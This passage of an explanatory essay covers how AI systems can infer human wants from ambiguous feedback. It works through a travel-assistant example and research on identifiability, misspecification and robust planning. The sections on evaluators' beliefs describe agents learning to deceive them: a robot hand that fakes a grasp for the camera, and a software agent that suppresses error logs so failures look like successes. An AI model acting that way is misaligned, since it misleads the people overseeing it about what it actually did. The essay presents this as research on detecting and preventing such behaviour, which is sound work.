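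| Suggested flight | Answer | Label if E is true | Label if S is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late one-stop | mep | yes | no |
| Early nonstop | dov | no | yes |
| Late nonstop | dov | yes | yes |
| Early one-stop | mep | no | no |

If S is true, "dov" means yes both times and "mep" means no both times. If E is true, each word means yes once and no once, so S is the more coherent reading. If the traveller uses the right word nine times out of ten, and all the combinations start out equally likely, S has a probability of about 98% after the four answers. The assistant has also learned, with a probability of about 99%, that "dov" means yes.

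The first two answers would have left E and S tied, because E explains them perfectly if "mep" means yes and S does if "dov" means yes. The tie would remain after a thousand more suggestions of these two kinds. E and S disagree about every one of them, so swapping both what the person wants and what the words mean gives exactly the same data. To break the tie, the assistant needs either a flight that E and S judge alike, such as the late nonstop, or one word whose meaning it already knows.

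Coherence can also mislead if the assistant allows too many meanings. Suppose it considers the possibility that the traveller is happy with any flight and that both words mean yes. This reading explains all four answers, but it would explain any other answers too. The assistant has to require that the words have different meanings, or give a lower probability to readings that would fit any answers.

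The same idea works for signals that aren't separate words. Grizou and his co-workers also applied it to recordings of brain activity in brain-computer interfaces. Recordings labelled "right" should look different from those labelled "wrong" if the labels are based on the true task. Labels based on a false task put a mixture of recordings in both groups, which makes the groups harder to tell apart.

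This approach needs a list of candidate tasks that contains the true one. Najar and colleagues avoid the list by giving the robot another source of information, such as a reward function or feedback with a known meaning. Their robot sees a person point left or right but isn't told which action each gesture refers to. As it learns from the reward which actions work, it links them to the gestures it saw in those situations. It can then use a learned gesture in every other situation where the person makes it. In simulation and on a real robot, the gestures sped up learning and reduced the number of teaching signals needed. But the robot must already have another way to find out which action is right, and it lacks one when it has to learn what the person wants.

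### What the person thought they were judging

A person can give a clear signal and still mislead the system because they misunderstood what the system did. Suppose a robot hand learns to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it appears to be holding the ball. A person watching the video approves of both this and a real grasp, but rejects a hand that stops beside the ball.

A system that ignores the viewer's beliefs has to find something that the first two cases share and the third lacks. It may infer that the viewer wants the ball hidden from the camera. If the system accounts for the viewer's belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can infer that they value grasping and reward the real grasp but not the trick.

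Lang and colleagues (2024) represent such beliefs as probabilities over everything that might have happened, moment by moment. People probably don't think in this much detail, and nobody could write it all down. It is more realistic to assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand". A human belief model then lists, for each course of behaviour, the features it really had and the features the person thought it had. Suppose a vector v gives the value that the person places on each feature. Then

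true reward = v · (real features)

reward as the person judged it = v · (believed features)

The system fits v to the feedback using the second line, then uses the first line to decide what to do. For the hovering hand, the feature "ball in the hand" is 1 in the second line and 0 in the first.

A designer is unlikely to guess exactly which features a viewer has in mind, but belief model covering is a weaker requirement. The designer's belief model covers the viewer's if, for every set of values the viewer might have, the designer's model contains a set of values that gives every behaviour the same true reward and the same judged reward. The features don't have to match. For example, "fingers closed around the ball" and "ball moves with the hand" might together represent the viewer's single idea of a grasp. A large pretrained model might supply a broad enough set of features, since it represents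 many of the concepts people use, but it would also have to predict which features a given viewer would believe to be present.

Covering ensures that the correct reading is in the hypothesis space, but the feedback may still not single it out. Adding features to be safe can make the correct reading harder to identify. If the designer adds "camera blocked" and the viewer never notices that the camera is blocked, this feature is always 0 in the judged reward. The feedback then carries no information about how much the viewer would mind a blocked camera, so the system could give that any value. The next section discusses how much ambiguity remains when people see only part of what happened.

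### Feedback that stays open to reinterpretation

All these methods choose from a list of response models that a designer wrote. Abram Demski argues in his research agenda *Learning Normativity* that the list should also be open to revision.

He starts from the premise that no kind of feedback is completely reliable. People mislabel examples, give wrong instructions and demonstrate tasks badly, and even dictionaries contain spelling errors. A system should therefore be able to decide later that a piece of feedback was wrong.

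The simplest way to allow for this is to treat feedback as uncertain. One method, called a Jeffrey update, sets the system's belief to a stated probability, such as 90%. Another, virtual evidence, specifies only how strongly the feedback supports a belief, such as nine to one. The two methods differ when the system already favours one answer. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the traveller wants nonstop flights, and the traveller says that they probably do. A Jeffrey update to 90% would make the assistant less confident even though the remark supported its belief, whereas virtual evidence of nine to one would raise its confidence to 99.9%.

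But both methods assume that the system knows which claim the feedback supports, whereas Demski's second premise is that the meaning of feedback can be as uncertain as its truth. When people call something "weird", they often mean "unusual" but sometimes mean "bad". When they say they don't understand, they may mean they don't approve. Demski therefore wants the system to attach a "cloud of possible interpretations" to each piece of feedback and to learn which ones people mean. It might learn, for example, that someone's answers are less careful just before lunch.

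A system should therefore store what people said as well as what it concluded. Suppose the traveller calls a route through Reykjavik "weird", and the assistant lowers the route's score and deletes the remark. If the traveller later calls a hotel they loved "weird", the assistant can't go back and correct the score. The holiday booking calculation allowed this kind of revision. Five later bookings changed the probability that the earlier answer had been about regret, but only because the designer had put regret on the list.

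The third premise is that the designer's method of interpretation is also imperfect. If developers can't write down what people want, they can have a system learn it, but then they have to specify how it should learn. If they can't do that perfectly either, they can have it learn how to learn, and so on. Demski thinks each step helps but leaves a new version of the original problem. He concludes that the system should be able to learn at every level. An assistant might start by taking the traveller's remarks literally, then learn from their complaints to consider what else they could have said, as Lin and colleagues' model does when it interprets "the JetBlue flight".

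The obvious objection is that this never ends. Jérémy makes it in a review of the agenda, written with the approval of his co-reviewers Adam Shimi and Joe Collman. He argues that learning a mapping from what people say to what they mean only restates the problem, because the system would have to learn the mapping from feedback it can't fully trust. People also can't comment on infinitely many levels. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski himself points out that if the higher levels stay very uncertain, learning at the lower ones becomes almost impossible.

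He replies that the assistant should apply what it learns at one level to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations helps it interpret a booking, choose between response models and decide how to revise them. If the traveller's hurried answers prove unreliable, the assistant can also be more cautious about a hurried remark on how to interpret their answers. One piece of feedback then helps at several levels, so nobody has to comment on each one separately.

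Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't carry a lesson about one response model over to similar ones. Suppose an assistant gives 25% probability to each of four response models, two of which treat silence as consent, one after a suggestion and the other after a price quote. The traveller objects to having silence after a suggestion treated as consent. If the assistant deletes that model, the other three each rise to about 33%, including the price-quote model, which is wrong in nearly the same way. To learn the general lesson, the assistant needs a prior that links the two models, so that evidence against one also lowers the probability of the other.

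Sharing reduces the feedback needed, but the result still depends on where the system starts. Jérémy asks what would provide feedback on the shared rules themselves, and notes that systems that examine their own reasoning may not all reach the same conclusions. Demski accepts that a system could misinterpret the feedback meant to correct it, so it has to start out interpreting simple feedback well enough for corrections to work. For example, an assistant that has the meanings of "yes" and "no" reversed, and never doubts them, will also misunderstand the answer when it asks whether it has understood.

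No working design exists yet. Demski sketched a design in which a single process produces its own goals and safety limits at every level, but concluded that it didn't achieve reinterpretable feedback. The design turns each piece of feedback into a fixed update, so a better understanding of what people mean doesn't change how it used their earlier feedback.

The demand may also be stronger than necessary. The choice formula has been useful even though people don't choose that way, perhaps mainly because it stops a system from becoming certain after a single choice. A system with a reasonable idea of helpfulness might do well enough without learning at every level. People may also be worse at judging abstract rules of interpretation than at judging a particular flight. Jérémy notes that the original agenda didn't show that its requirements were essential for safety, although Demski later gave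 further reasons for them. For the travel assistant, a short list of response models and a complete record of the traveller's remarks would already allow many corrections. The case for learning at every level is stronger when designers can't predict how people will give feedback, or can't correct the list later.

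## What further feedback can and cannot settle

A complete record of the traveller's remarks lets the assistant revise its conclusions, but however much feedback the assistant receives, it can't tell apart two readings that always predict the same feedback. If the hypothesis space doesn't include the right reading, more feedback may make the assistant certain of a wrong one.

### Readings that predict the same feedback

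*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes how ambiguous a kind of feedback is by sorting reward functions into groups. Let f be the rule that turns a reward function into unlimited feedback of that kind, for instance the probability of every possible answer. Reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). This division of reward functions is called the invariance partition of f. Unlimited feedback shows which group contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

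For choices between late nonstops and early one-stops, E and S are in the same group, but a different question can split that group. Other groups are harder to split.

Suppose a household robot can be in the hall or the kitchen, and at each step it either stays or moves. It always starts in the hall, and each step counts half as much as the one before. On one reading, the person likes the robot being in the kitchen. On the other, they like it entering the kitchen and dislike it leaving.

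| Step | Reward for being in the kitchen | Reward for entering and not leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −2 |

Going to the kitchen and staying there earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 under one reading and 2 + 0 + 0 + … = 2 under the other. Going in, coming straight out and staying in the hall earns 1 under both. Every plan that starts in the hall has the same total under either reading, so comparing whole plans can't separate them, and neither can watching the person steer the robot. The second column of rewards comes from the first by potential shaping:

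R₂(s, s′) = R₁(s, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the rooms before and after the step, γ is the discount of one half, and Φ assigns each room an arbitrary number, in this case 0 for the hall and 2 for the kitchen. Any reward that Φ adds for entering a room is cancelled by a later subtraction.

Comparing single steps does separate the readings. Someone who likes the robot to be in the kitchen is indifferent between a step into the kitchen and a step spent there. Someone who only likes it to enter would choose the step into the kitchen 88% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. The kind of feedback therefore matters as well as the amount, as Skalse and colleagues' results show:

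| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations, showing every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations with errors that follow the choice formula | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole courses of behaviour | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting point, and the reward of steps that can't be reached |
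| Bradley-Terry comparisons of stretches of any length | Only the reward of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments nearly everything but their order |

People who make mistakes reveal more than people who don't, because the frequency of Bradley-Terry errors gives information about the size of reward differences, which elimination does not. Size matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a traveller prefers a nonstop flight to one with a short stop, and a short stop to a long one, and a standby ticket gives an even chance of the nonstop or the long stop. If the rewards for the three flights are 2, 1 and 0, the ticket is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed short stop. If they are 2, 0.1 and 0, the ticket is worth ten times as much as the short stop, though the order of preference is the same.

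Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. Part of the information comes from the assumed response model, so the inferred sizes will be wrong if people's errors follow a different curve.

Combining two kinds of feedback helps if each can distinguish between some reward functions that the other cannot. But most kinds leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting feedback in several environments.

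### When the remaining ambiguity does no harm

A system rarely needs the exact reward function. Let g be whatever the system will compute from the reward function, such as the best plan. The ambiguity of the feedback doesn't affect this result if g is the same for every member of a group, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The robot can store either kitchen reading, because both lead it to enter the kitchen and stay. But the choice of reading matters if the robot also has to predict how the person would judge a single step.

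Most kinds of feedback are good enough for choosing the best plan in the environment the feedback came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception because of cases like the standby ticket.

A change of environment can turn harmless ambiguity into a serious problem. Suppose one in ten travellers on a certain route misses the connection, and the assistant learns only from which flights the traveller books. The bookings depend on the average reward, 0.9 times the reward for making the connection plus 0.1 times the reward for missing it. Three very different pairs of rewards give the same average:

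| Reward for making it | Reward for missing it | Average if 10% miss it | Average if 50% miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | −4 |
| −1 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

All three predict the same bookings until a new timetable makes half the travellers miss the connection. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the chances of an action's outcomes change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward. The result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome. Asking the traveller whether they would rather make the connection or miss it would rule out the absurd pair, but watching more bookings under the old timetable would not.

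Feedback from people who are still finding out what they like leaves a similar gap. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many film genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero over time. A system can then do nearly as well as the person by treating their latest choice as the best one. In the simplest setting, its total loss is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the person's.

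But no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards from such a person. For every method, there is some learner for whom the errors keep adding up at a constant rate. A recommender could safely keep suggesting thrillers without ever determining whether comedies were a close second. The frequencies of the person's choices do reveal the sizes if the person's estimates of the rewards approach the truth, their choices follow the choice formula, and the designer has fixed the sum of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave several other cases as conjectures.

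### Separating wants from rationality

These results assume that the response model is known. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what behaviour shows about preferences when the model is unknown.

They start by assuming that the machine knows the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, so watching longer would add nothing. The policy comes from a reward function R and a planner p, neither of which the machine can observe. The planner is the procedure, including every bias, that turns wants into behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits if applying the planner to the reward function, written p(R), gives the observed policy.

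Any reward function is consistent with the observed behaviour when paired with some planner. The simplest such planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and a machine that acts on its best guess takes a large risk. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, for any plan the machine follows, there is a reward function under which the plan's loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any plan under any reward function.

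Scientists meet this kind of problem all the time and usually deal with it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both p and R. They then construct three absurd explanations that are about as short as possible. For the traveller they would be:

- The traveller wants nothing and makes these bookings anyway.
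- The traveller wants to make exactly these bookings, each for its own sake, and does so.
- The traveller wants to avoid exactly these bookings and always does what they want least.

An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines of code to that description, so it is close to the shortest possible.

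A similar construction can turn any sensible explanation into an opposite one that fits the same choices. If "avoids stopovers and plans fairly well" fits, so does "loves stopovers and plans fairly consistently to avoid what they love". In the choice formula, β · R equals (−β) · (−R), so reversing both signs leaves every probability the same. The programs for the two explanations are almost equally long, so we can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

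The last step in the argument is that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but call it a conjecture. A realistic planner has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a planner would have to include the size of the effect. Judgements about which behaviour is irrational also vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions. Someone who settles on one explanation therefore adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

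One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed in which a single character stands for the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their result to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable, but choosing one because it gives the right answer would itself add the missing assumption. The conjecture could also be false. Even then, the sensible explanation and its reversal would still be tied, and confusing those two would be a serious mistake on its own.

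One proposed reply is that biases are efficient uses of limited computation in the environment where people evolved, so the machine could work out what planner to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to carry out, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

The most natural objection is that people work out each other's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them would let a machine infer the rest from data. Asking the traveller doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, because an answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the machine has to assume something like "people usually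 say what they mean".

The choice formula already contains a normative assumption because it requires β to be zero or larger, which excludes the traveller who always books what they like least. The assistant that learned whether the traveller was judging by regret also relied on this assumption. The argument therefore does little to weaken methods that use a short list of plausible response models. But it does show that a system with no starting assumptions about wants or rationality cannot infer both from observation, however much data it has.

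### Evaluators who see part of what happened

People's answers also settle less when they have seen only part of the behaviour they are judging. If they see everything and their comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited answers determine the total reward of every course of behaviour up to a constant, which is enough to find the best plan. Lang and colleagues studied what happens when people see only something like a log file.

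A system that ignores the problem learns how good its behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues give the example of a software agent that installs a graphics driver and then a package called CUDA, and can suppress the error messages. If the evaluator takes a log without errors as a good sign, the agent learns to hide failures. They call this deceptive inflation, which means looking better by making the evaluator overestimate the result more. In another example, a sceptical evaluator doubts that a silent installation worked, so the agent prints a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. They call this overjustification, which means accepting a worse result to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. They prove that, when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that wrongly looks best must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that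 doesn't look best.

Suppose the system knows exactly what the evaluator believes after seeing each log. Let G list the true total reward of every course of behaviour, and let B be the table of the evaluator's beliefs. Then B · G gives the total reward the evaluator expects for each log, and unlimited comparisons reveal it up to a constant. If some other list G′ satisfies B · G′ = 0, and G + G′ could also come from a reward function, then none of the evaluator's answers can distinguish G from G + G′.

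For example, a log that reports a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off the error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that it had. If an ordinary success is worth x and a success with errors switched off is worth y, the system can learn only 0.8x + 0.2y from the evaluator's answers. If that sum is 1, x and y could both be 1, or x could be 0 and y could be 5. A system that adopts the second pair will switch off error messages every time, even though its model of the evaluator is perfect. Belief model covering doesn't prevent this, because it ensures only that the true reading is in the hypothesis space.

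No such ambiguity remains in the example with the long log, because the only changes that would leave the evaluator's answers the same don't correspond to any way of adding up rewards over the steps.

Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated evaluator, in two settings each. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Remaining ambiguity explains that version's one failure, but it was also present in one of the successes, which the researchers attribute to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards if exact beliefs would have left no ambiguity. If ambiguity would remain even with exact beliefs, the evaluator has to see more, for instance by inspecting some cases in full or by questioning the system about what it did.

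### Confidence in the least bad reading

So far the true reading has been among the candidates. Suppose now that the traveller wants to be home before a child's bedtime, but the assistant still considers only E, S and C. The traveller makes 40 bookings, each a choice between two flights, and every reading favours one of the two. Nonstop flights tend to arrive a little earlier, so S matches 24 of the bookings, while E matches 20 and C matches 16.

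With the usual probabilities of 0.9 for a match and 0.1 for a mismatch, each extra match multiplies a reading's likelihood by nine. The odds are 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1 for S over E and about 43 million to 1 for S over C. The assistant gives S a probability of 99.98%.

Yet S explains the bookings badly. If it were true, we would expect about 36 bookings to match it, and the chance of 24 or fewer is less than one in a million. The "none of these" reading, which gives every booking a probability of 0.5, would fit more than 100,000 times better. Bayes' rule didn't show this because it scales the candidates' probabilities to add up to one, however badly they all fit. More bookings of the same kind would make S look even more certain.

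The assistant could also have noticed the problem by estimating how reliably the traveller follows each reading. S matches 60% of the bookings, so suppose the assistant replaces 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.6 and 0.4. S's lead over E then falls to about 5 to 1, and the probability of S falls to 81%. Confidence in S would still grow, only more slowly, and another few hundred bookings would make S nearly certain again. The low reliability is the better warning because it would stay near 60% however many bookings arrived.

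### Learning less when nothing fits

Robots can use this warning to decide how much to learn from a person. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach of *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* from pushes to demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the reward weights and β, called its situational confidence. If some weights explain a demonstration well, the robot infers those weights and a high β. If none do, β is low for all of them, and as β approaches zero, the demonstration leaves the probabilities of the weights unchanged.

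Pushes need a faster method. The robot works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows, and estimates

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the weight the person is assumed to put on saving effort. Suppose a push of strength 3 straight down would have brought the cup as close to the table as the person's push did. If the person pushed with strength 3.1, little of their effort went in other directions. If they pushed with strength 5, mostly sideways, β̂ is about 26 times lower than in the first case, and they were probably correcting something other than the cup's distance from the table.

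From example pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot learns how β̂ relates to the probability p that a known feature explains a push. It then multiplies the usual update by p:

θ̂(new) = θ̂ − α · p · ΔΦ

The minus sign appears because the weights θ̂ describe costs here, not rewards. When p is 1, this is the ordinary correction rule, and when p is 0, the robot learns nothing.

To test the method on demonstrations, the researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it assigned low confidence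 to every set of weights.

The warning failed when the participants' demonstrations of protecting themselves began from a different position. Some of these paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The robot made the opposite error with distance to the table, a feature its model did include. The mathematically best path dropped to the table at once, but people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked confusing, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

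In the main study of corrections, 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, pushed the robot arm in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature that needed correcting, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than learning from every push at full strength. In the other two, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but didn't find it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This fits the method's design, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't supply the missing feature.

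Bobu and colleagues point out that a more flexible hypothesis space makes it harder to detect when the correct reading is missing, because some reading will explain almost any single input. Only many varied inputs can show that no reading explains them all. Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong response model, because both make the person look unreliable.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

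A person can look unreliable, or even seem to consistently prefer worse options, because the designer misjudged which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

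The mistake can reverse the conclusion completely. Suppose the traveller hates stopovers, but the company's booking site offers only a one-stop and a two-stop flight, and they book the one-stop. The table gives the probability of that booking under the choice formula, if each stop lowers or raises the scaled reward by 2.2:

| Options the assistant assumes | Avoids stopovers | Likes stopovers | Doesn't care |
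|---|---|---|---|
| One-stop and two-stop (the real ones) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Nonstop and one-stop | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

In the second row, which is the dangerous case, the traveller chose the better of two poor flights, but it was the worst flight on the assistant's list, so the assistant concludes that the traveller likes stopovers. With all three flights on the list, the assistant wrongly favours the view that the traveller is indifferent to stopovers, but it has no more reason to think the traveller likes them than avoids them.

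Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated the best available route through grids containing lava, and a simulated robot made mistakes about which routes were available. The median regret was zero in every class of mistake, so a typical mistake didn't change the robot's plan, but the average varied by class. When the best route wasn't available to the person but the robot's list contained all of the person's real options, the average regret was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6. When the robot's list also left out some of the real options, the average was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. The person's chosen route could be the worst one on the robot's list only in this second case.

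If the person would choose the same route from either list, and the robot is equally likely to have either list, the average harm is exactly zero, because every harmful swap has a helpful counterpart in which the wrong list happens to make the robot more confident of the truth. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might because of the word "goal". This small difference stopped them from demonstrating a route that avoided the lava, and the robot learned badly wrong rewards.

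Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming that a person chose from too many options rather than too few. They drew most of their lists of options at random, so the advice needs testing with real people's oversights. A robot can easily detect that its list is wrong when the person chooses something that isn't on it, and can then fall back on a safe plan.

### What each approach shows

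Every approach that keeps several readings has both of these limits, but they show up differently. When two readings predict the same feedback, elimination keeps both, and anyone inspecting the set can see them. A weighted sample keeps them in the same ratio as the prior, so a designer who sees 90% for one of them may mistake the starting assumption for evidence. Rerunning the update with a different prior reveals the mistake, because the ratio will change as much after a thousand bookings as after ten. In an ensemble, the split between the two depends partly on how training happened to distribute the heads.

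When the right reading is missing, strict elimination may leave an empty set, as it did in the travel example, although a single mistake in the feedback can cause that too. Allowing for mistakes makes an empty set a less reliable test for a missing reading. With the 40 bookings in one batch, batch cutting that allows 20% false labels requires 32 matches and rejects all three readings. If it allows 40%, it requires only 24, and S alone survives and appears certain. HELiX never empties its set, because it compares each hypothesis with the best one available. To detect a missing reading, its designer would have to check whether even the best hypothesis has a high average loss.

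When every reading in a sample explains the feedback poorly, the weights and effective sample size don't reveal the problem, because both are calculated after normalising. The likelihoods before normalising do reveal it, since they are low for every sampled reading. Designers can compare them with the likelihood under the "none of these" reading. The same check works for readings that a language model writes as sentences, if the system converts them into probabilities of choices.

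In an ensemble, all the heads do badly on the new person's answers, but this may not be clear from a few labels. If 100 heads were guessing independently, about five would get at least eight out of ten labels right. Reweighting would favour those five, and the ensemble would seem to have adapted. Testing the chosen heads on answers not used to choose them would reveal the mistake.

Poor predictions alone don't show what is wrong, because a traveller who books at random would produce them too. Asking the same question twice, which helped to tell one traveller from a couple, can rule out random booking. Someone whose choices matched S 60% of the time by chance would give the same answer twice 52% of the time. If the answers agree much more often than that, the bookings have a pattern that S misses. The pattern may come from a want, a belief or a set of options that the designer left out, and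 repeating the question won't show which.

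## Acting and asking while several readings remain

Repeating a question can show that no reading explains the bookings, but the traveller may still need a ticket today. The travel assistant then has to book, or ask something, with the readings it has: the traveller avoids early departures (E), avoids stopovers (S) or wants the cheapest ticket (C). Suppose three flights are on sale. The early nonstop and the late one-stop are equally cheap, and the late nonstop costs much more. The table gives each flight's reward under each reading, and its average reward under the posterior after choice 2 and after choice 3:

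| Flight | E | S | C | Average after choice 2 | Average after choice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early nonstop | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.05 | 5.67 |
| Late one-stop | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.47 | 5.67 |
| Late nonstop | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6.63 | 6.06 |

### Three rules for acting

An assistant that maximises expected reward books the flight with the highest average reward. That is the early nonstop after choice 2 and the late nonstop after choice 3, when E and S are tied and the late nonstop does fairly well under both. If the posterior is accurate, no other rule gets more reward in the long run. But after choice 2 the assistant takes a 9.5% chance of a reward of 0, and it would take the same chance of something much worse if the rewards under the other readings were high enough.

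A more cautious assistant protects the traveller against the worst plausible reading. Here every flight scores 0 under some reading, so the assistant can't choose until it decides which readings are plausible. If it ignores readings with a probability below 6%, C drops out after choice 2, and the assistant books the late nonstop, which scores at least 7 under every remaining reading. This gives up 2.42 points of expected reward to guard against E. Raising the cut-off slightly, to 10%, excludes E too, and the assistant books the early nonstop instead.

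Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, blend the two rules. Their method chooses the plan with the highest value of

λ · (expected reward) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average reward over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 10%. After choice 2, if the assistant books the early nonstop, E makes up 9.5 of those ten percentage points and the other 0.5 earns 10, so the CVaR is 0.53. For the late nonstop, C makes up 5.3 points and the rest earns 7, so the CVaR is 3.32. The early nonstop scores higher with λ = 0.75 (6.92 to 5.80), but the late nonstop scores higher with λ = 0.5 (4.97 to 4.79).

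The feedback doesn't determine λ, so the designer has to set it according to how much harm a mistake could do. In Brown and colleagues' example, a self-driving car should slow down when it meets an unknown object in the road, but a robot vacuum can carry on when it meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. They also argue that planning only for the worst case leads to absurd behaviour even when the stakes are high, such as a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

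The blend was tested on a factory machine that wears out over four stages. Replacing parts is expensive, and the cost of leaving them alone is usually low but occasionally very high, especially late in the machine's life. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the plan with the highest expected reward never replaced anything. The most cautious plan always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the two stages before it. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduced the worst losses while lowering expected reward only slightly.

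The method uses linear programming to find the best plan, so it needs known dynamics and a limited set of situations. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics. Neither version can protect against a reading that is missing from the posterior.

### A written goal as evidence

A system can keep several readings of a goal even when someone has written it down. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on terrain with only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward function doesn't assign a sensible value to lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

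Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as a choice she made with a particular environment in mind. The assumption is that she probably wrote something that produces good behaviour there. If w is a candidate for the weights she really has in mind, then

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β · w · φ)

Here φ lists the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over w. Because the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ is 0. What Alice wrote is then equally likely under every possible weight on lava, so the robot keeps all of them.

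The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to compare the written reward with every other reward Alice could have written and work out the behaviour each would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two shortcuts. The robot can compare the written reward with a sample of alternatives, or it can treat the behaviour the written reward produces as if Alice had demonstrated it β times and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

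Representing uncertainty helps only if the robot also uses it when planning. Suppose the short route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, the detour takes six steps, and each step gives a reward of −1. The weight on lava could be −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability. The short route then scores −14, −4 or 6, an average of −4, while the detour always scores −6. A robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava because the −10 and 10 cancel out in the average, whereas one that plans for the worst sampled reading takes the detour because −6 is better than −14.

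In simulation, the cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that obeyed the written reward, even when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed about the new terrain, so the robot went to a target that both recognised. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, since it could mistake lava for the target. The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, so the experiments don't test whether real designers make the kinds of error the formula assumes.

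Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because comparisons leave the zero point of reward open. The zero point doesn't affect which option has the highest expected reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. If we measure each flight's reward in the travel example relative to the late nonstop, the late nonstop scores 0 under every reading and each of the others scores −7 under one, so the late nonstop is the cautious choice. If we measure relative to the early nonstop instead, both other flights have a worst score of −10, so the early nonstop becomes the cautious choice even though nothing about the traveller has changed.

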